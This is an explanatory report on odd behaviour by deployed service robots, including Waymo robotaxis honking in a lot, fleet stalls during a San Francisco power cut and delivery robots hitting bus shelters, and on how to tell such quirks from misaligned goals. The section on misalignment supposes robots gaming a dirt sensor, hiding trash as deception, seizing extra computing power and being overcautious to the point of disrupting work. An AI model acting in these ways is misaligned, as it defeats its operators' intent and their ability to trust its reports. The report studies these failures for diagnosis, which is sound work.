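# Odd and playful behaviour in deployed service robots, and how to tell it from misaligned goals

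## What counts as odd behaviour, and what counts as a misaligned goal

A service robot is a machine that does useful work for people with some degree of autonomy, such as cleaning a floor, carrying a parcel or keeping someone company. Makers sold almost 200,000 of them for professional use in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Service robots see global growth boom* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The standards organisation ISO reserves the word "robot" for machines with some autonomy, according to the IFR's *World Robotics*, so an arm that a person steers from elsewhere is only a "robotic device". The IFR's statistics also leave out self-driving passenger cars, which it assigns to the car industry, and most drones. This report counts robotaxis and drones (meaning flying ones throughout) as service robots too, because they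 work among people and puzzle them in much the same way.

Sometimes a service robot does something unplanned that looks playful or social. Its operator, the company or person who runs it and is responsible for it, must then decide whether to treat the behaviour as harmless, patch the robot or withdraw it from service.

An operator who treats a harmless quirk, such as a badly chosen animation, as a threat takes a working robot out of service, and the staff go back to carrying trays. The opposite mistake, treating a misaligned goal as a quirk, is harder to notice because the patch stops only the act that people saw, and the system reaches the same end another way.

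How funny an incident was is a poor guide to whether the robot has a misaligned goal. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make errors at random, such as putting no cup under the machine. People laughed at 35 per cent of the 43 errors, but they also laughed when no error was under way in 33 per cent of the 39 recorded interactions. The researchers could check the laughter against a list of the errors they had planted, which an operator with a video clip and a worried email from a hotel cannot do.

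### The parts of a service robot

A robot acts on what its cameras, microphones, depth sensors and touch sensors detect, so problems can start there. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) distinguish a fault, such as poor lighting, from the error it causes, such as a mistaken face recognition, and from the failure that people see. If a robot greets a stranger like an old friend, the only problem may be that the lobby is too dim.

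The sensor data go to software that decides what to do. In older robots this was mostly a planner with rules written by engineers. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes the design that became dominant, with a deliberative planner at the top, a sequencing layer in the middle and a behavioural controller at the bottom. A learned policy is a neural network that turns an instruction and a camera image into movements. Its behaviour comes from training, which replaces most of the written rules.

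Newer designs use a language model for planning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this model the orchestrator. An action model, or more generally an executor, carries out the plan. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes, and issues steps such as packing the rain jacket. The executor turns each step into a few seconds of movement, including closing the gripper. The orchestrator checks whether each step succeeded before issuing the next.

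The language model never controls the motors directly. *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol* (2026) explains that the model outputs a request to use a tool, and other software executes the request and returns the result. The software around the model that gives it messages, tools and memory is called its scaffold (roboticists usually say "harness"). In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Grid Robotics adds two parts that run without waiting for the model. A real-time controller keeps the robot's body stable, and an event monitor watches for urgent events, such as a person entering the workspace, and can stop the robot's motion under a fixed safety rule.

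Unplanned behaviour can enter at any of these points, and a bystander sees only the result. The orchestrator may write a step like "Carefully organize the workspace", which, as *Physical Agentic AI* points out, may not correspond to anything the robot can do. The orchestrator may also be too cautious. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) uses the word "overcompliance" for caution so excessive that it disrupts the work, and a humanoid that keeps backing away from its human colleague could easily seem shy. If the robot talks, unplanned behaviour can also come from its persona, the character that a language model presents. The model's training, its prompt and the conversation so far all shape this persona.

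The connections between a robot's components matter as much as the components. In one example from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a grasping skill reports that it has picked up a blue cup while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. A well-built orchestrator checks the camera and tries again. One that relied on the report would move the empty hand to the table and try to set down the cup. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that mismatches in timing or representation between planner and controller can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would generate alone.

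The remaining two parts, the expressive display and remote operation, are somewhat separate from the others. The expressive display is the set of eyes, lights, sounds and gestures that a robot shows to people. It often runs separately from the software that decides what the robot does, so a smile on the screen may be unrelated to what the robot plans to do. Remote operation means that a person controls or assists the robot from elsewhere. It can cause odd behaviour if that person acts oddly or responds too slowly.

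In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and delayed Waymo's robotaxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the human "fleet response" agents who answer these requests. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and in some cases added to the congestion. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed robotaxis blocking one another and suggested that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a blockage if it treats each car as independent. Waymo attributes the delays to the dark signals and the backlog of requests, though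 a cluster of stationary driverless cars looks coordinated to a passer-by.

### Naming the cause

Behaviour is unplanned if it departs from the specification, which is what the operator intended and wrote down about how and where the system should behave. For example, a specification might say that a delivery cart gives way to people in the corridors of one hospital. The location matters because the same cart in a crowded shopping centre in December might keep giving way until closing time while still following the rule.

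An interface fault is a cause in the controls, prompts, alerts or signals that people and the system use to interact. For example, a cart might play its cheerful arrival tune when a wheel jams because both events trigger the same alert. *RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents a dataset of medical-robot failures, distinguishes errors that originate inside the robot from errors that users experience through mismatch or miscommunication, even when the hardware and software work correctly. So a log that shows every component working does not rule out an interface fault.

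A learned habit is a behaviour that training reinforced but that serves no further aim of the system. Much training adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher score, the reward signal. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that this score is only a proxy for the task. Training can also reinforce behaviour that merely happens to accompany a high score. If a waiter robot dipped its tray before each turn in the runs that scored well, it may keep doing so for as long as it works.

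A misaligned goal is an aim that the operator did not intend and that the system pursues by different means as circumstances change. For example, a cleaning robot that aims for a low reading on its dirt sensor might skip dirty rooms. If someone locked it in a dirty room, it would stay on the one clean patch, and if that patch became dirty, it would tilt the sensor off the floor. Unlike the tray-dipper, which dips whether or not the dip achieves anything, the cleaner changes its behaviour to get the same result. Investigators therefore value counterfactual tests, in which they rerun a situation with one thing changed to see whether the behaviour changes. A system can acquire a misaligned goal through goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for an aim that matched the intended one only in training.

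Some machines are too simple to have misaligned goals. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish autonomous robots from automated systems, such as a driverless underground train, which follow fixed rules and cannot learn or develop goals of their own. An automated system can still behave unexpectedly, but only because of its rules or the situation it encounters. Autonomous systems differ in how much they decide for themselves. Some find their own way to a given goal, others also generate sub-goals, and a few keep learning open-endedly, a level that van Lier and colleagues call remote from what applied robotics requires. In most robots now in use, then, an unintended goal would have to arise while the robot was pursuing an assigned task.

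Other people and the surroundings can cause odd behaviour, as can the more obvious sources: values, training and the interface. Honig and Oron-Gilad class failures from both people and surroundings as "interaction failures". People contribute through slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting to switch the robot off), mistakes, and deliberate violations, such as directing a robot into a wall. Researchers had paid little attention to human error when Honig and Oron-Gilad published their review in 2018. Of the 52 studies they covered, almost all of those that specified an error dealt with technical failures, and none focused on human error.

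The coffee robot shows how a person can cause behaviour that looks like the machine's own. When someone put a hand in the arm's working space, the arm paused and a loudspeaker told them to move it. From the back of the queue, it would have looked as if the robot had stopped work to scold a customer. Surroundings alone can have the same effect, as the dark traffic lights did. Often people and surroundings both contribute. Van Lier and colleagues, for example, mention a hurried driver who ignores a traffic sign, which leads a self-driving car to predict the wrong move.

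### Two senses of "misalignment"

The word "misalignment" turns up in nearly every argument about these incidents, and people use it for two different things.

Sinha and colleagues use the term broadly. Writing about generalist robots, which take open-ended instructions, they call a robot misaligned when its behaviour violates the values of the people affected or of society, even though the user meant well. They then divide misalignment by where it appears. Reasoning misalignment appears in the plan, as when a robot works out how to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Action misalignment appears in the execution, as when a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips. In reasoning-action misalignment, the robot produces a sensible plan and then acts against it, or does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. This last kind is a problem for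 anyone who hopes to settle a case by reading the robot's written reasoning, because that reasoning may not match what the robot does.

The same taxonomy covers rude gestures and dismissive body language, including a robot rolling its eyes at a user. That breadth makes sense for a safety engineer, because the user has the same grievance whatever caused the behaviour.

An operator needs to know why a robot rolls its eyes at customers before deciding what to do about it. Somebody may have attached an animation file to the wrong event, which a designer can fix in an afternoon. Training may have reinforced a habit, in which case the robot needs retraining. It is also conceivable, though unlikely, that the robot aims to get rid of customers quickly. Deleting the eye-roll would then leave that aim in place, and the robot will find another way to be unwelcoming.

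The narrow sense therefore requires an aim that the system pursues. Sinha and colleagues discuss something close to this: instrumental goals, which a robot adopts in pursuit of its main task without having been trained to have them. A robot with hard assignments might try to upgrade its own computing power. A cleaning robot might sweep the trash under the rug, which they list as harmful deception. But a single sweep under the rug could also be a plain habit, if rooms in that state had scored as clean during training. Telling the two apart requires removing the rug and seeing what the robot does. From here on, "misaligned goal" refers only to the narrow sense.

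The narrow sense does not take harm into account. An interface fault can break somebody's wrist, while a misaligned goal may cause only minor trouble for months. Honig and Oron-Gilad therefore grade the severity of a failure separately from its source, rating both its effect on the robot's functioning and its effect on people's willingness to accept the robot afterwards. The upcoming ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds material on functional safety, which helps in judging how bad an incident could get. Even if an operator establishes that nobody could have come to harm, they still have to find out why the robot behaved as it did.

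### What a robot's form leads people to expect

The people who report odd behaviour have expectations of the robot that its designers partly created. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish a robot's medium, meaning the wheels, grippers, voice or screen through which it acts, from its form, meaning what the medium signals about the robot's abilities. Someone who sees a humanoid expects it to be able to lift a box, and to do so roughly as a person would. But a robot may be able to do more or less than its form suggests. Boston Dynamics' Atlas looks human but has more degrees of freedom than a human body, so it can stand up in ways no person could, and a bystander cannot anticipate everything it might do. Eyes that cannot see suggest an ability the robot lacks, and a human voice or the label "friend" can mislead in the same way.

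A robot's form affects both of the operator's errors. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that users often have to infer causes from what they observe, their expectations and common narratives. Common narratives about robots are largely about feelings and rebellion. People tend to apply these stories to a stalled machine with a face, whereas they mostly call maintenance about a stalled box on wheels, though both may run the same software. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite findings that people also sometimes mistake intentional but unexpected behaviour for an error. The link between symptom and cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists.

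Van Lier and colleagues recommend that designers bring a robot's appearance closer to its abilities, either by removing misleading features or by changing what the robot can do. Where a mismatch has to stay, they recommend demonstrations and plain descriptions of how far the robot's appearance differs from what it can do.

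## Robotaxis that honked at each other at night

In late July 2024, Waymo began using a rented lot at Second and Harrison Streets in San Francisco to park and recharge its robotaxis between rides. Randol White, who lived next door, was glad at first. He told the Los Angeles Times that the baseball crowds who used to park there were sometimes rowdy, and that empty cars seemed like perfect neighbours (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). Then the cars started honking at one another at all hours. According to Just Auto, the noise peaked at around 4 a.m. and again in the evening rush hour.

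### From the first complaints to the last fix

NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the start of the honking to 28 July. Sophia Tung, a software engineer on the 13th floor of a nearby building, woke to it at around 5 a.m. and pointed two cameras at the lot. She began a round-the-clock livestream, set to lo-fi music, on 5 August according to NewsNation, or in July according to NBC Bay Area. Residents had also complained through Waymo's support page, but Tung said the company responded only after the livestreams and news coverage.

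By 12 August Waymo was telling reporters that it had identified the cause and was working on a fix, and it released a first software update at about the same time. The cause was a recently added feature that made a car honk if another car reversed too close to it. In a statement printed in The Verge's *Waymo released a software update to solve its San Francisco “honkfest”*, Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli said the feature had worked well in the city, but the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own parking lots.

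Tung's stream recorded the cars honking again at 4 a.m. on Saturday 17 August, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* called the fix a work in progress. On Monday 19 August Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined the livestream to apologise and answer questions. By then Waymo had updated all its cars, and Tung told ABC7 News that there had been no honking on Sunday night.

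It is less clear what each update changed. NBC Bay Area reported that the fixes stopped the cars honking at each other "in and around this lot", and Waymo told ABC7 News that it would love a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles. This suggests that Waymo silenced the horn by location, and that the cars still could not tell another robotaxi from a car with a driver. The first update may have failed because it had not yet reached every car, or because it covered the lot but not the street outside, where waiting cars sometimes lined up.

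### A rule for one car in a lot full of them

Nihalani explained that Waymo had added the horn feature to reduce collisions, including those that would not be its own car's fault. Suppose a van backs out of a driveway towards a stationary robotaxi. The robotaxi detects a vehicle reversing towards it and getting too close, so it honks. The van's driver, who was looking at a phone, brakes. The gap stops shrinking, so the robotaxi stops honking.

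In the lot, the reversing vehicle was usually another Waymo backing into a parking space. The car in the next space honked, as it would have at a vehicle reversing towards it on the street. But the arriving car had no distracted driver to warn. It could already sense its surroundings in every direction, and it still had to get into the space. According to Digital Trends, any parked robotaxis nearby would start honking when another one reversed in, so each arrival could set off several horns.

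heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes "chain reactions" among the cars. That could suggest that one honk set off another, but the rule as Waymo described it depends on movement and distance, not on sound. A chain could still form through movement, for instance if a car backed up to make room and came too close to the car behind it. Tung's observations fit this. She noticed that the honking got worse when cars "bunched up" in the lot or when the queue reached the street, and she told ABC7 News that this happened when cars came back or went to charge at about 2 a.m. or 5 a.m.

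The number of possible encounters also grows faster than the number of cars. If a lot holds n cars, each can meet n − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice. That gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Cars in the lot | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 40 | 780 |

Four times as many cars therefore make about 17 times as many pairs. The number of pairs is an upper bound on how many different pairs could meet, not a count of honks. Two cars at opposite ends of the lot may never come near each other, while two neighbours might set off a horn several times in one night. If each arriving car passes close to only three parked ones, honks increase roughly in line with arrivals, and they increase faster only if a jam makes cars shuffle back and forth. Christopher Cherry, another resident, recalled a couple of honks here and there at first and more as the lot filled, which fits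 either rate of growth.

Waymos on the streets mostly encountered cars with people in them. Even a long trial with one robotaxi would not have shown what happened when dozens parked together.

Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty* joked about "gossip sessions" and robotaxis learning to flirt before it explained the safety rule. Human drivers use their horns to scold each other, so honks exchanged across a car park sound like an argument. The cars were reacting to each other, which strengthened that impression, but each reacted only to a shrinking gap. To follow the rule, a car has to detect a vehicle, its direction of travel and its distance, without remembering the previous honk or predicting how the other car will respond. According to Waymo, as reported by NBC Bay Area, each car did not identify the car next to it as another Waymo, and honked as it would at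 a human driver.

The honking is a simple case of collective behaviour, a pattern across a group that isn't in any member's instructions. Waymo had written a rule about reversing cars, and its robotaxis honked every night because they applied it many times in a small space.

### How far the explanation rests on Waymo's word

The explanation is less well confirmed than the many news reports suggest, because the account of the rule comes from Waymo. When NBC Bay Area asked for comment on the day of Nihalani's appearance, a spokesperson referred it to the livestream. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, also attributes the honking to the design of the horn feature, but its summary is labelled "AI generated" and is hardly independent confirmation.

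Residents' observations and videos are independent evidence, and they match the rule. The horns sounded when cars reversed near one another, and the noise rose with congestion. If the cars had been pursuing their own aim, such as keeping rivals out of a favourite space, they should also have honked at cars that drove in forwards and, once Waymo restricted the horn, tried something else, like blocking the entrance. The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024) reported that thousands of people were still watching the lot every day more than three weeks after the stream went viral, so somebody would probably have noticed such behaviour.

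The relapse of 17 August fits an incomplete patch better than a misaligned goal. The cars went back to using the same horn in the same place, while a system pursuing a goal would be expected to try a different method. The relapse is still the most suspicious part of the story, since a misaligned goal could also survive a patch.

It is unclear how much of the honking feature engineers wrote by hand. According to Waymo's website, as quoted by NewsNation, the software is designed to "recognize when honking may help alert other drivers", and this could involve a trained network. But if a network mistook a parking manoeuvre for a danger, that would show at most a learned habit rather than a misaligned goal. Replaying a recorded night with the reversing rule switched off would settle the question, but would require Waymo's recordings and software.

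A learned goal is therefore very unlikely. The better explanation is a gap in the specification, which covered public streets but not the company's own car park.

### The power cut of December 2025

In the parking lot, one car's movement set off another car's horn. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. During that outage, Waymo's cars affected one another mainly by waiting in the same queue for remote staff to confirm that junctions with unlit traffic lights were safe to cross.

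After the power cut, Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller outages, and the company was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour a car that requests help is behind 300 others and waits ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Other robotaxis may then get stuck behind it, causing a traffic jam even though each car is driving cautiously.

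The official figures for the stalls count either stoppages or vehicles. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as does KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The stoppage count is more plausible, because KQED puts Waymo's national fleet at about 3,000 vehicles, and 1,500 separate cars would mean that half the fleet stalled in one city. Some cars probably stopped more than once.

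KQED also reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators, about one for every 43 cars. SFCTA says the company declined to disclose this ratio, among other details, at a city hearing in March 2026. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, and a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, mentions six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closing a road at Alamo Square.

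Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service sooner. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests two other possibilities. The cars may have rejected advice from remote staff, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would have. Waymo confirmed the backlog in its statement but did not say how much of it came from how the company managed the queue.

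Waymo addressed the problem by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said the company could now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and the cars would not need to contact remote assistance. That should shorten the queue, but one wrong message could affect every car at once.

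A technical fault can also stop a fleet. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a system malfunction that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. A bystander could not have distinguished this from the jam in San Francisco, where the cars were working but waiting for an answer.

### Other fleet behaviour in 2026

Waymo's cars showed several more group patterns in 2026. In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after some of them blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May and updated its software after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Perhaps the update made the cars stop more readily at water, though Waymo had not yet commented on the new stalls.

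Earlier that month, three Waymos drove into the same construction zone. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), this was one of two incidents that led California to bar the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Cars with the same software may misjudge the same scene in the same way, which can look as if they are following a leader.

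Residents have also complained about empty robotaxis gathering on quiet streets, much as delivery robots have clustered in Chicago. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) describes cars repeatedly parking on residential blocks in Westchester at all hours. In WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*, a resident of an Atlanta cul-de-sac said about 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. When a neighbour put a children-at-play sign in the road, eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn around.

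Waymo said it had "already addressed this routing behavior", which at least places the cause in how the cars choose or receive their routes. According to Straight Arrow's *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs*, the company did not answer when the outlet asked why the cars had gathered there. Each car may have picked the street by the same rule, or Waymo's own dispatch software may have sent them all, in which case they really were acting under common direction.

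## Delivery robots that seemed to have feelings or wills

Delivery robots share pavements and bike lanes with people, and many have eyes made of lights or drawn on a screen. In 2026 witnesses described one that flashed hearts after a crash, one that did not leave when police told it to, and one that appeared to chase a pensioner. The hearts made the first robot seem to have feelings, while the other two seemed to have wills because of how they moved. But a robot's face may be no guide to why it drove where it did.

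### Heart eyes in Philadelphia

In May, a driver hit a delivery robot in central Philadelphia. Ashley Oteri, who saw the crash, said the robot seemed unfazed and flashed heart eyes on its screen, according to 6abc's *Delivery robot has run-in with driver in Center City Philadelphia* (2026). After a short pause, it drove on with a dented tyre. 6abc gives no explanation from the robot's owner, so it is unclear what triggered the hearts.

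The robot may have shown hearts after the crash for several mundane reasons. The screen might cycle through friendly faces on a timer, and the hearts were next. The software might show hearts to anyone standing close by, and people gather after a crash. Or a designer may have chosen hearts to appear whenever the robot sets off again after a stop. The owner could narrow this down with a record of every time the hearts appeared. If they also appear at kerbs and traffic lights, they probably had nothing to do with the crash.

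The hearts would serve a misaligned goal only if they got the robot something, such as gentler treatment from drivers, and the robot tried another method when the hearts failed. Nothing in Oteri's account suggests this.

### The broken bus shelters in Chicago

A Serve Robotics robot broke a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town on 22 March. Popular Science, which dates the crash a day later, describes videos in which the robot gets almost halfway past the shelter and then suddenly veers into the glass. It stands still for a few moments, then blinks its googly eyes and backs away.

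Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, later said that three internal sensors had failed at the same time. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, reports his account. He may have meant only that the sensors missed the glass, which is how AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) summarises the company's account. A laser beam can pass straight through a clean pane, so even a working sensor might report an open path.

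Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, suspected that the light and the reflections off the glass had changed. He said dirt and snow make a shelter easier to detect in winter, until a rainstorm washes the glass clean.

This could explain why all three sensors missed it. Suppose each one misses one obstacle in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if all three depend on light and none of them reliably detects clean glass, the second and third sensors add almost no protection at a clean bus shelter. One of Kumar's doctoral students, Malakhi Hopkins, is working on an ultrasonic sensor for this reason, since glass reflects sound.

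Serve updated its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. The robot's eyes play no part in the explanation or the fix, and it would have hit the glass without them, whatever made them blink.

Two days after the Serve crash, a robot from a rival company, Coco Robotics, smashed through another shelter on the city's North Side. The crash looked almost identical to Serve's but had a different cause. Some people online blamed a new navigation system trained partly on images from Pokémon Go players, but Coco told Popular Science that the robot's sense of location had nothing to do with it. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice-president, told the reporter of the GRASP Lab article that dull weather had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter.

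### An apology in the robot's voice

A few weeks after the West Town crash, Serve put an advertisement on the repaired shelter. The company wrote it in the robot's voice, with a joke about taking "breaking into the market" too literally, an apology for its dramatic entrance and a promise to do better.

Presumably nobody believed the robot wrote the advertisement, but it still presents what happened as the act of a clumsy character who now regrets it. Serve's engineers, not the robot, can keep the promise to do better, and they had already changed how it drives near shelters. Kashani was clearer when he spoke for himself and said the company had made a mistake and owned it. Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition to pause the city's robot trial, was thinking about who might have been standing behind the glass.

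Designers have reasons to make robots charming. Norwegian SciTech News' *Can Pepper the robot be a good playmate* (2026) notes that people engage more with robots that have human-like features in health, education and entertainment. A delivery robot sometimes needs a stranger to push it out of a rut or press the button at a crossing, so it helps if strangers like it.

Decorative expressions plausibly make witnesses' reports less useful to the company when something goes wrong, though this is unproven. A person who watched the Serve robot's face would remember a blink. An engineer would rather hear that the robot was already halfway past the shelter when it turned, because that suggests it had been following a clear path and then lost track of the glass. If the company had tied the blink to a real event, such as the sensors restarting, the witness's memory of it would have been useful evidence.

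Friendliness can also arouse suspicion. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people turn down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a survey that included "superficial state deception", in which a robot displays a state it does not have. About half the participants who considered this type of deception called it unjustifiable. Participants tended to blame unacceptable deceptions on the robot's developers or owners.

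### Refusing to leave

In June, police in Chandler, Arizona, sent a SWAT team to a house over a possible weapons incident. A DoorDash delivery robot called Dot then rolled into the scene. Dot is 5 feet tall, weighs 350 pounds and has a top speed of 20 miles an hour (Klebanov, 2025, *Meet Dot*), so an officer could not easily carry it away.

According to ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* (2026), the delivery robot Dot disregarded commands to leave. The Romanian news agency Mediafax wrote that the robot "refused" and that officers had to adapt their plan for entering the house. The officers set off a stun grenade nearby and eventually called DoorDash, whose technician took Dot away on a truck. In a statement quoted by Moritz, a legal writer for FindLaw, DoorDash said that its robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely.

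The two accounts may describe different moments. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that Dot continued towards the police perimeter after officers told it to turn around. DoorDash's statement covers only the stopping and waiting. Dot may have driven on until people or vehicles blocked its way, and then waited as its software required.

Stopping is a sensible default for a robot that cannot tell what is going on, because a stationary robot is unlikely to hit anyone. Inside a police perimeter, though, the robot needs to leave. It is unclear whether Dot could recognise a spoken order, and a company might not want it to obey every stranger who shouts, since some might try to steal the food. Police need a way to move the robot without having to reach the company first. The robot may have behaved "as designed", but that doesn't show that the design was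 adequate. The most likely cause is an interface fault combined with a gap in the specification, which apparently did not cover police who need the robot to leave.

DoorDash could check this by replaying the episode with a command to return to base. If the robot turns around and leaves, it was not trying to stay. The industry also had some warning, because a video of another delivery robot driving past police tape into a crime scene had spread widely in September 2022.

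### Crowding a pavement

On Monday 31 August, a woman running in Chicago filmed a group of Coco robots blocking the pavement and captioned the video "Run route was crowded this morning." The company apologised and blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change route at the same time as they left their station for the day (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

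Like the honking robotaxis, the robots needed no shared plan to form a group. If each robot received the same wrong route at the same time, a crowd would form even if none could detect that the others were robots. Coco did not say whether a person or a program made the error. Either way, an investigator should examine the system that sends the robots out, since examining one robot from the crowd might reveal nothing wrong with it.

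### Fleeing and giving chase in Moscow

In October, a video from Moscow appeared to show a delivery robot pursuing an elderly woman with a shopping trolley. The Russian station Radio 1, in *Российская пенсионерка пыталась спастись от преследующего ее робота доставки*, describes her running along a footpath while the robot closes to within a few metres. The clip, from a Telegram channel, ends with the robot still behind her. Radio 1 says the robot may have had a navigation fault, mistaken her for an obstacle, or just been following its route. The Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat gives the same three possible explanations and adds that she was walking at first and later began to run.

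That last detail makes it more plausible that the robot was following its ordinary route. If the robot travels at 6 kilometres an hour and she walks ahead of it at 4, the gap shrinks by about 33 metres a minute, so a robot that starts 30 metres behind catches up with her in under a minute. If she hears it, looks round and hurries on along the path, which is also the robot's route, it will seem to be chasing her.

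The obstacle explanation is weaker, because a robot that treats a person as an obstacle should slow down or steer around her. The best evidence would be whether the robot followed her across the grass when she left the path, since an ordinary route could not explain that. Neither outlet reports whether it did, so the cause remains open.

Three months earlier, another Moscow robot had supposedly fled after an accident. It pulled away from a block of flats, hit a parked car, turned around and drove off along the pavement. *Робот-доставщик впервые в истории скрылся с места ДТП в Москве* (2026), by Gazeta.ru, called it the first delivery robot in Russia to leave the scene of an accident without waiting for the traffic police or the car's owner. The company's press office, quoted by Mail.ru News, did not explain why the robot left. It replied that its robots follow the traffic rules, that it contacts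 the people involved after an incident, and that insurance covers each robot for up to 500,000 roubles.

A robot would be fleeing only if it detected the collision and drove away because of it. A robot that detected only a blocked path would also turn around and take another route. The company could compare this case with times when a robot met a wall or a closed gate. If it turned and left in the same way, rerouting around an obstacle would be enough to explain the behaviour, without assuming guilt.

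In March 2025, Moscow's traffic police accused a delivery robot of creating a "deliberate" obstruction by driving along a pavement and forcing pedestrians into the road. The operator faced a fine of 300,000 roubles, according to Афиша Daily's *В Москве ГАИ попыталась оштрафовать робота-курьера на 300 000 рублей*. The company replied that the robot had no intent and could not have had any. A district court sided with the company after viewing video in which the robot kept to the edge of the pavement and stopped when people approached, and a higher court rejected the police's appeal. The judges could decide the case from the robot's behaviour without ruling on its intent.

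In an earlier case at Arizona State University, a robot from the company Starship knocked an employee over, began to drive away, and then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground, according to a police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. If a person had done this, the second approach would look like an attack. A robot might make the same movement to get back to a blocked route, and the woman had no way to tell why it was reversing.

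### What people inferred from 117 videos

In *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues studied how the public explains this kind of behaviour. In November 2022 they searched TikTok for delivery robots with the words "lost" and "why", and found 612 videos. Removing duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and heavily edited clips left 117. They took up to 50 of the top comments on each video and discarded those that were off-topic, ambiguous or plainly joking, which left 2,067. Three researchers then sorted the comments by theme. Their labels agreed 65 per cent of the time in an early round, so they revised the scheme and reached 85 per cent on a test batch.

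People filming the robots often assumed the robots were responding to them. When one stopped on an empty pavement, the person filming said, "It sees me, so it stopped." Another stepped aside apologetically for a robot that kept turning back and forth. Drivers reversed their cars to make room for robots that were only waiting for the road to clear.

The commenters described the robots in human terms, although most of the robots looked like boxes on wheels:

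| What the comment did | Number of comments |
|---|---|
| Called the robot "he" or "she" | 87 |
| Gave it a human thought | 73 |
| Compared its behaviour with a person's | 47 |
| Called it "little guy" or similar | 39 |
| Gave it a trait, such as "polite" | 37 |
| Gave it a feeling, such as "nervous" | 30 |
| Called it a machine or a vehicle | 20 |

Another 39 comments mentioned robots taking over, as in science fiction. People who called a robot "scared" were usually watching one wait at a junction or stop near a person. Few of these robots had much of a face, so removing the googly eyes would not stop people from attributing feelings to them.

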